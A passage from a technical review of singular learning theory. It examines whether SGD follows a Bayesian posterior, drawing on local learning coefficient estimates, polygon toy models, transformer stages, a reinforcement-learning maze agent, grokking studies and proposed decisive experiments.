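| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺ | 8.5 | 0.0618 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 | 6.38 |

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, running six chains for each of ten datasets at every sample size. In a version with five inputs, the free energy formula correctly predicted that one variant of the square would never dominate the posterior, even though it fits better than the ordinary square. Comparisons with the formula are less reliable below 400 examples, where many samples are far from any known polygon. At 4,000 examples, the chains got stuck near their starting points.

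Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a square and 400 others from posterior samples for 100 examples. The loss plateaued at the values of known polygons and fell suddenly between plateaus, and the estimated LLC rose at each fall. Some very degenerate squares had negative estimates, but the researchers consider the ordering correct.

### The crossover sample size

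The free energy formula gives the sample size at which the posterior should change from pentagon to hexagon. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 per example and its LLC is higher by 1.5, so the two leading terms balance when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n

The predicted crossover is at n = 445, well below the 600 to 700 examples at which the sampled posterior changed. Chen and colleagues improve the prediction by including one of the constants that the leading terms omit. The hexagon has larger weights, so a standard Gaussian prior penalises it by an extra 6.38 − 3.62 = 2.75. Adding 2.75 to the right side moves the crossover to 601.

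| Calculation | Crossover, in examples |
|---|---|
| Loss and LLC only | 445 |
| With the prior penalty | 601 |
| With the prior penalty and half the loss | about 1,320 |
| Observed in posterior samples | 600 to 700 |

The third row reflects an inconsistency in the paper. Chen and colleagues define the model's density as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error, but their prediction uses the full squared error. Halving the difference in loss roughly doubles the crossover. The match at 601 is meaningful only if the sampler also used the full squared error. If it didn't, other omitted constants must have compensated for the missing factor of ½.

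The crossover is sensitive to these constants, which include the widths of the curved directions and the range over which the pentagon's free parameters can move. Near 600 examples, each unit added to the constant shifts the crossover by about 55 examples, so a tenfold error in relative volume would shift it by nearly 130. The crossover also varies by chance, because on 600 examples the difference in total loss between a given pentagon and a given hexagon has a standard deviation of about 4 across datasets, equivalent to a shift of more than 200 examples. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the change and its order of magnitude, but agreement to within a few per cent is partly luck.

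### Bayesian antecedents and saddles

Under the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, each sudden transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues define this counterpart loosely. The posterior probabilities of the solutions before and after the transition only have to change order at some sample size, even if both are always small.

This makes the hypothesis easy to satisfy. If the constants are ignored, an antecedent exists when n/log n equals the rise in LLC divided by the fall in loss. Any transition that lowers the loss a little and raises the LLC a lot has such an n. Once the loss is known to step down as the LLC steps up, antecedents almost always exist, so finding them adds little evidence.

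The order of the transitions is a slightly stronger test. As the amount of data grows, the posterior first makes the changes that reduce the loss most per unit of added LLC. In Chen and colleagues' longest SGD sequence, the change from a square to the pentagon reduced the loss by about 0.018 per unit of LLC, and the next change, to 5⁺, reduced it by only 0.005. The hypothesis requires this order, but a method that follows the steepest slope would also tend to produce it.

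The rival account is based on such a method. Gradient flow, which has no noise, slows near a saddle of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero. It then escapes along a downhill direction and approaches another saddle with lower loss. This process, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, produces the same plateaus and sudden drops in loss without any sampling.

Gradient descent without noise can also produce a rising LLC, as in the deep linear networks described earlier, which learn one mode at a time. For a two-layer network of 12 × 12 matrices, Aoyagi's formula gives an RLCT of 54 for a target of rank 0, and 57, 59.5 and 62 for ranks 1, 2 and 3. When noiseless gradient descent learns three modes in turn, the LLC therefore rises in steps, much as it does for a posterior with growing data.

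Some experiments could separate the two accounts:

| Experiment | If SGD follows the posterior | If it moves from saddle to saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Train on fewer examples than the critical number | It stays with the simpler solution | It still moves to the lower training loss |
| Start at the complex solution, with few examples | It returns to the simpler one | It stays |
| Remove the minibatch noise | Transitions that cross barriers stop | Transitions continue |
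| Start closer to the saddle | The average wait barely changes | The wait lengthens with the log of the inverse distance |

Chen and colleagues' runs provide evidence on the first of these. By the free energy formula, the posterior should favour 5⁺ over the pentagon only above about 1,600 examples. With the 1,000 examples they used, it favours the pentagon by about 30 to one, yet SGD moved from the pentagon to 5⁺. A posterior at a lower temperature would favour this move, but it would favour the hexagon even more, and no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. In this network, SGD seems to have followed the available downhill paths rather than the posterior's ranking.

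A looser version of the hypothesis treats each further pass through the data as if it added examples. The first two experiments cannot refute that version, but it predicts little beyond the order of the transitions, which both accounts can explain. Runs that get stuck would be more informative, because gradient flow can remain in a local minimum forever, while a sampler at positive temperature eventually leaves. Lavie and colleagues left the stuck runs out of their attention experiments, so those experiments do not test this difference.

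### Stages in transformers

Nobody can sample the global posterior of a language model, so studies of larger networks examine only training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers, a language model with about three million parameters and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned to solve a new linear regression problem from the examples in each input. They smoothed the LLC curve of each run and divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off.

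The language model had five stages. It first learned which word fragments tend to follow which, then common longer sequences. In the third and fourth stages it formed an induction circuit, a pair of mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copy what came next. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples in the input, then learned to use them, and finally specialised to the kind of problem in its training data. Other random seeds gave similar stages. Statistics based on the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between the regression model's stages.

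These results support the LLC as an indicator of internal change, since most stages coincided with changes that Hoogland and colleagues measured in other ways. The evidence about the posterior is much weaker. They call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy, and they estimate the LLC throughout training, including at weights that are not minima. Without posterior samples or critical sample sizes, we cannot check whether the stages have Bayesian antecedents.

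In some stages the LLC fell. If the loss also falls during such a stage, the leading terms of the free energy favor the end of the stage over its beginning at every sample size, so they provide no antecedent. Hoogland and colleagues make the general point that the constant terms could still provide one. But the sequence claim predicts less with each exception that has to be attributed to the constant terms.

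### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, first released in January 2026, extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected return and the agent's. The generalised posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of recorded episodes. The researchers proved a free energy formula for this posterior, assuming that no episode earns more than the optimal return from its starting state. From the formula, they predicted that training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

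They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that searches for cheese in a grid of 11 × 11 cells. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise anywhere. The mouse's policy, computed by a convolutional network, typically went through three phases:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
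| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The figures come from 25 independently trained networks. Regret fell sharply at each transition, while the LLC rose. The researchers used an adaptive sampler, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The saddle-to-saddle account also predicts these staircases, but the free energy formula makes a more specific prediction about the middle phase. If the constants are ignored, the posterior should pass through phase 2 only if that phase achieves at least a third of the total reduction in regret, because it accounts for about a third of the total rise in LLC. Some networks skipped phase 2, particularly when the discount factor was close to 1, so that a longer route to the cheese reduced the return only slightly. Phase 2 then improves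 the return less, so skipping it is consistent with the formula, but also with gradient descent, since a smaller improvement means a weaker gradient towards phase 2.

The researchers use the posterior to make predictions, which they then test. This is reasonable, but a successful prediction supports the posterior account over the rival account only if the two predict different results.

### Why a rising LLC says little about preference

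The preference claim concerns solutions of equal loss, but in an opposing staircase the loss changes at every step. An optimiser that only reduced loss, regardless of the LLC, would produce the same staircase if the better solutions available to it were more complex. A test needs solutions with the same loss and different LLCs, but among the polygon solutions, 5⁺ and the hexagon have the same LLC and different losses.

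The end of the reinforcement-learning runs comes closer to such a test. During phase 3, the policy and its regret hardly changed, but the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run. The researchers interpret this as SGD settling into simpler representations of the same policy, as we would expect if it prefers low-RLCT regions. However, the earlier theorems show that gradient noise can also push weights towards flatter places without lowering their true LLC. This movement would also lower the estimate if the sampling chains were too short to equilibrate along the shallow directions.

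## Testing the choice between solutions of equal loss

Testing whether SGD prefers solutions with lower LLCs requires two solutions with the same loss but different LLCs, so that reducing the loss cannot explain the choice. They should also perform equally well on new data from the same source, because otherwise their losses will diverge as the dataset grows. Two studies from 2026 come close to this, one by changing which algorithm a network learns and the other by following a network from memorising to generalising.

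### What the posterior predicts

Suppose solutions 1 and 2 have equal loss and equal multiplicity, and solution 1 has the lower LLC. The free energy formula then gives the odds in its favour as

P₁/P₂ ≈ C · n^(λ₂ − λ₁)

With an LLC gap of 1.5, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the odds by 10^1.5, or about 32. The constant C covers everything that does not change with n, such as the prior density at each solution and the width of the valley around it. On a plot of log odds against log n, the gap is the slope of a straight line and C sets its height.

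The constant can easily hide the preference at any one dataset size. If C is one in a million, the posterior shares are:

| Examples | Odds for the lower-LLC solution | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 to 1 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

An experimenter who looked only at 1,000 examples would conclude that the posterior prefers the solution with the higher LLC. The split between the solutions at a single sample size is therefore weak evidence, since some value of C will fit it. But the slope can be measured by comparing two sizes. With 100 independent runs at 1,000 examples and 100 more at 10,000, the standard error of the estimated LLC gap would be about 0.27, and 1,000 runs at each size would reduce it to 0.08. The two solutions must be fairly evenly matched for this to work. If C were 1, the odds at 1,000 examples would already be 32,000 to one, and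 every run would end at the same solution.

If SGD instead samples from a tempered posterior at the temperature T = ηc/(2B) from the earlier section, 1/T replaces n in the formula. Adding data at a fixed learning rate and batch size would then leave the odds unchanged, and a tenfold larger batch would multiply them by 32.

### Steering a network between two algorithms

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could label all of them correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested. On 1,000 such strings, 66 networks followed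 the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many of the others were in between.

Both rules are correct for the whole training distribution, so extra data of the same kind would not favour either. This makes the task well suited to an equal-loss test. *Patterning* used it to ask whether changing the LLCs changes the networks' choice. The researchers took 30 of the trained networks and estimated how much extra weight on each of 1,024 training strings would raise the LLC of each solution. Two kinds of string stood out:

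- *Almost nested* strings are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. More weight on them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
- *Almost equal* strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones over much of their length. More weight on them should raise the LLC of the counting solution.

The researchers generated about 19,000 new strings of each kind. They replaced some of the ordinary negative examples in the 200,000 training examples with several copies of each string, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

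| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Average accuracy under the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | Fell for both, more for nesting | 49.7% |

Both changes moved the networks towards the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. The researchers meant the second change to raise the counting solution's LLC, but it lowered the nesting solution's instead.

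The study's interventions assume that SGD matches the posterior. It acknowledges that this is "a hypothesis rather than a theorem" and counts the successful interventions as further evidence for it. The predictions could have failed, so their success is some evidence. But the new strings also change what gradient descent learns first. An almost nested string follows the nesting rule until its last two characters, so a network with a rough version of that rule will often accept it, while a network that counts will reject it because the totals differ. Almost equal strings have the opposite effect, because their totals nearly match but they usually break the nesting rule in many places. An optimiser that took whichever rule reduced the loss faster would therefore respond to both datasets in the same direction as the posterior.

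The size of the effect is hard to compare with the theory. If each network followed one rule completely, an average accuracy of 31% would mean that about 70% of networks followed one rule and 30% the other. With 200,000 examples and the same constant C for both solutions, that split corresponds to an LLC gap of only 0.07. A larger gap could produce the same split if a difference in C offset it, and these cases can't be distinguished because the study kept n fixed.

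The LLC estimates may also be closer to a measure of flatness than to the LLC itself. The sampler used an effective sample size nβ of 100 and a pull γ of 500 towards the trained weights. By the formula in the previous section, a direction with curvature h adds ½ · h/(h + 5) to the estimate. For curvatures well below 5 this is roughly h/10, so the estimate is mostly a scaled sum of curvatures. The experiment therefore shows that a geometric measurement can help to predict which data will change a network's choice, but it does not show that the LLC is the cause.

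### Grokking as a move to lower LLC

In grokking, a network memorises its training data long before it generalises, then abruptly improves on new data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* interprets this as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Across 100 random seeds, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell. As it fell, validation accuracy rose sharply while training accuracy hardly changed.

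This is what we would expect from a preference for low LLC, but the study does not measure how often SGD chooses one solution over the other. An appendix calls SGD "formally a Gibbs sampler", meaning that it samples a tempered posterior, but the derivation replaces the gradient noise covariance with the identity matrix. The limitations section makes a weaker claim, describing the work as an account of which basin is statistically preferred and leaving the connection to SGD open.

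Memorising and generalising solutions also fail the equal-loss condition, because their losses are similar on the training set but very different on new data. A network that has memorised 1,000 pairs will probably get the next pair wrong, so it is no longer a solution once that pair is added to the training set. As data are added, the posterior would increasingly favour the generalising solution even if both solutions had the same LLC.

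The paper's formulas do not establish the order of the LLCs either, so the claim that the LLC falls rests on the estimates. For a modulus p and K hidden units, the formulas give upper bounds of pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising one. In the main experiment, these are 27,136 and 80,896, so the generalising solution has the higher bound. The two bounds are not really comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as fixed and counts only the output weights. The paper also notes that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, which would lower the second bound.

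After the network had generalised, the LLC estimate kept falling while the trace of the Hessian rose. A drift towards flatter solutions would not produce this combination. The researchers suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that still mattered. This could happen even if gradient noise did not favour low LLC.

Weight decay is also the leading rival explanation of grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a generalising solution needs smaller weights than a memorising one to produce equally confident outputs, so weight decay favours it even though the network learns it more slowly. Memorising takes larger weights as the dataset grows, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising.

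They tested this by training networks until they generalised on addition modulo 113, then continuing the training on only a small part of the data. Below a critical dataset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and this size barely depended on the strength of weight decay. They also ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of these 200 runs ended with intermediate accuracy, as if the network contained both solutions.

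These experiments vary n and start from a chosen solution, as a test of the preference claim should. But weight decay gives the optimiser (here AdamW) a downhill path from one solution to the other, so it can make the move without sampling. Varma and colleagues concede that grokking can also occur without weight decay, though more slowly, and suspect that some other bias of gradient descent then has the same effect. That bias could be a preference for low LLC.

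### Four decisive experiments

A better test would use a pair of solutions that are equally good on the whole data distribution, as in the parentheses task. Ideally, the solution with the lower LLC would also be the sharper one, so that a preference for low LLC and a preference for flatness predict different choices. The table compares three hypotheses about SGD.

| Experiment | SGD samples a tempered posterior | SGD drifts to flat or low-noise places | The starting point and learning speed decide |
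|---|---|---|---|
| Increase n, lowering the temperature as 1/n | Log odds rise in a straight line with log n, and the slope is the LLC gap | The flatter solution wins, with no fixed relation to the LLC gap | Shares hardly change |
| Start at the higher-LLC solution | Runs leave, and the final shares do not depend on the start | Runs leave only for somewhere flatter or less noisy | Runs stay |
| Swap full-batch descent, SGD and SGLD | SGD matches SGLD | SGD and SGLD choose differently | All three agree |
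| Measure probability currents | None | Currents are likely | Runs stop, so there is no steady state to measure |

*Varying n.* Li and colleagues needed about 25 hours on one modern GPU for their whole set of networks. At the same rate, 3,000 runs of the first experiment would take under 300 hours. The network's width should stay fixed, because *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger networks need less data to switch from memorising to generalising. A useful second version would vary the batch size at a fixed n, which changes the temperature without changing the data.

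Runs should start from both the higher-LLC and the lower-LLC solution. If SGD samples a posterior, the rates at which runs leave the two solutions determine the odds between them, so a solution that runs leave 32 times as often as the other should end up with one thirty-second of the other's probability. Runs that never leave are harder to interpret, because a barrier may be in the way or the noise may have vanished, as it did on the degenerate lines in the toy simulations. Adding a little noise to the labels would distinguish these cases, because it restores movement along a connected valley but rarely carries a run over a high barrier.

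One test is to train from each set of initial weights with SGD, full-batch gradient descent and SGLD, so that any difference comes from the noise. Full-batch descent shows where a run would end without noise, and SGLD shows what Langevin noise does in the same amount of time. The temperatures of SGD and SGLD are hard to match, because SGD's noise differs between directions and so has no single temperature. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* compared SGD with full-batch descent plus artificial noise of the same total variance on two image datasets. SGD generalised better than the version with isotropic noise.

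Its analysis explains why the match is incomplete. Starting from a minimum with Hessian H, noise with covariance Σ initially raises the expected loss at a rate of ½Tr(HΣ). At a minimum with one direction of curvature 10 and 99 directions of curvature 0.01, noise with covariance proportional to the Hessian raises the loss about 83 times as fast as isotropic noise with the same total variance. Researchers should therefore run SGLD twice, once with SGD's total noise variance and once at a temperature that gives SGD's average excess loss. If SGD behaved like a Langevin sampler, both runs would have the same temperature.

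In an appendix, Lau and colleagues compared SGD with entropy-SGD, a variant that uses short sampling runs to search for regions of low free energy. In 80 runs on handwritten digits, entropy-SGD ended at lower estimated LLCs. Plain SGD evidently does not reach as low an LLC as is possible in 200 passes through the data, although the two methods may also have reached different losses.

To detect a current in SGD, one can test whether runs go round three or more regions more often in one direction than in the other. Two solutions are not enough, because in any steady state as many runs cross from the first to the second as cross back. The same measurement on SGLD should give roughly zero, which would check the method. A current would rule out Langevin dynamics at any temperature as a description of SGD, but SGD could have a current and still prefer regions with low LLCs.

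### Confounds and controls

SGD may reach the solution with the lower LLC more often only because more of the random starting weights lead to it. The share of full-batch descent runs that reach each solution measures this directly. Another control is to change the scale of the starting weights while keeping the prior fixed, which would leave the posterior odds unchanged but probably change the sizes of the basins of attraction. *Patterning* combined ten sets of starting weights with ten orders of the data, and the same design can help test this explanation. If the basin of attraction determines the solution, runs with the same starting weights should mostly reach the same solution whatever the order of the data.

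Learning speed could also explain which rule a network follows, because a network that has already fitted the data with one rule has little gradient left to learn another. Li and colleagues saw some signs of this in one-layer networks, which often went through a phase of judging the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 still judged them this way at the end of training. Researchers should record the share of networks following each rule at several times after the training loss has levelled off. If the preference acts through noise, these shares should keep changing, whereas an early lead from faster learning should not grow.

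Weight decay affects the choice in ways that are hard to predict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it favoured the counting rule in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule in networks with two. It also interferes with the scaling test, because a fixed penalty of (κ/2)‖w‖² on the average loss acts as a prior that gets stronger as n grows. If the squared norms of two solutions differ by 10 and κ is 0.001, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples changes the log odds by 45, while an LLC gap of 1.5 changes them by only 3.5. To keep the prior fixed, κ must be proportional to 1/n.

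Small differences in loss can be just as harmful. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states in general form the balance that gave the crossover from pentagon to hexagon. By that balance, a loss difference of 0.0001 per example begins to outweigh an LLC gap of 1.5 at about 180,000 examples, fewer than the parentheses task uses. Two networks with equal accuracy can still differ this much in loss, because they can give the same answers with different confidence. The comparison therefore requires measuring each network's average log loss on a large set of fresh examples.

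Finally, the errors in the LLC estimates have to be smaller than the difference between the estimates. If each has an independent error of 0.5, the predicted factor of 32 could plausibly be anything from 6 to 160. In the grokking study, estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings. Fixed settings make the estimates comparable with one another, but predicting the slope requires their absolute values. Tests should therefore start with models whose LLCs are known exactly, such as polynomials and deep linear networks, before moving on to transformers.
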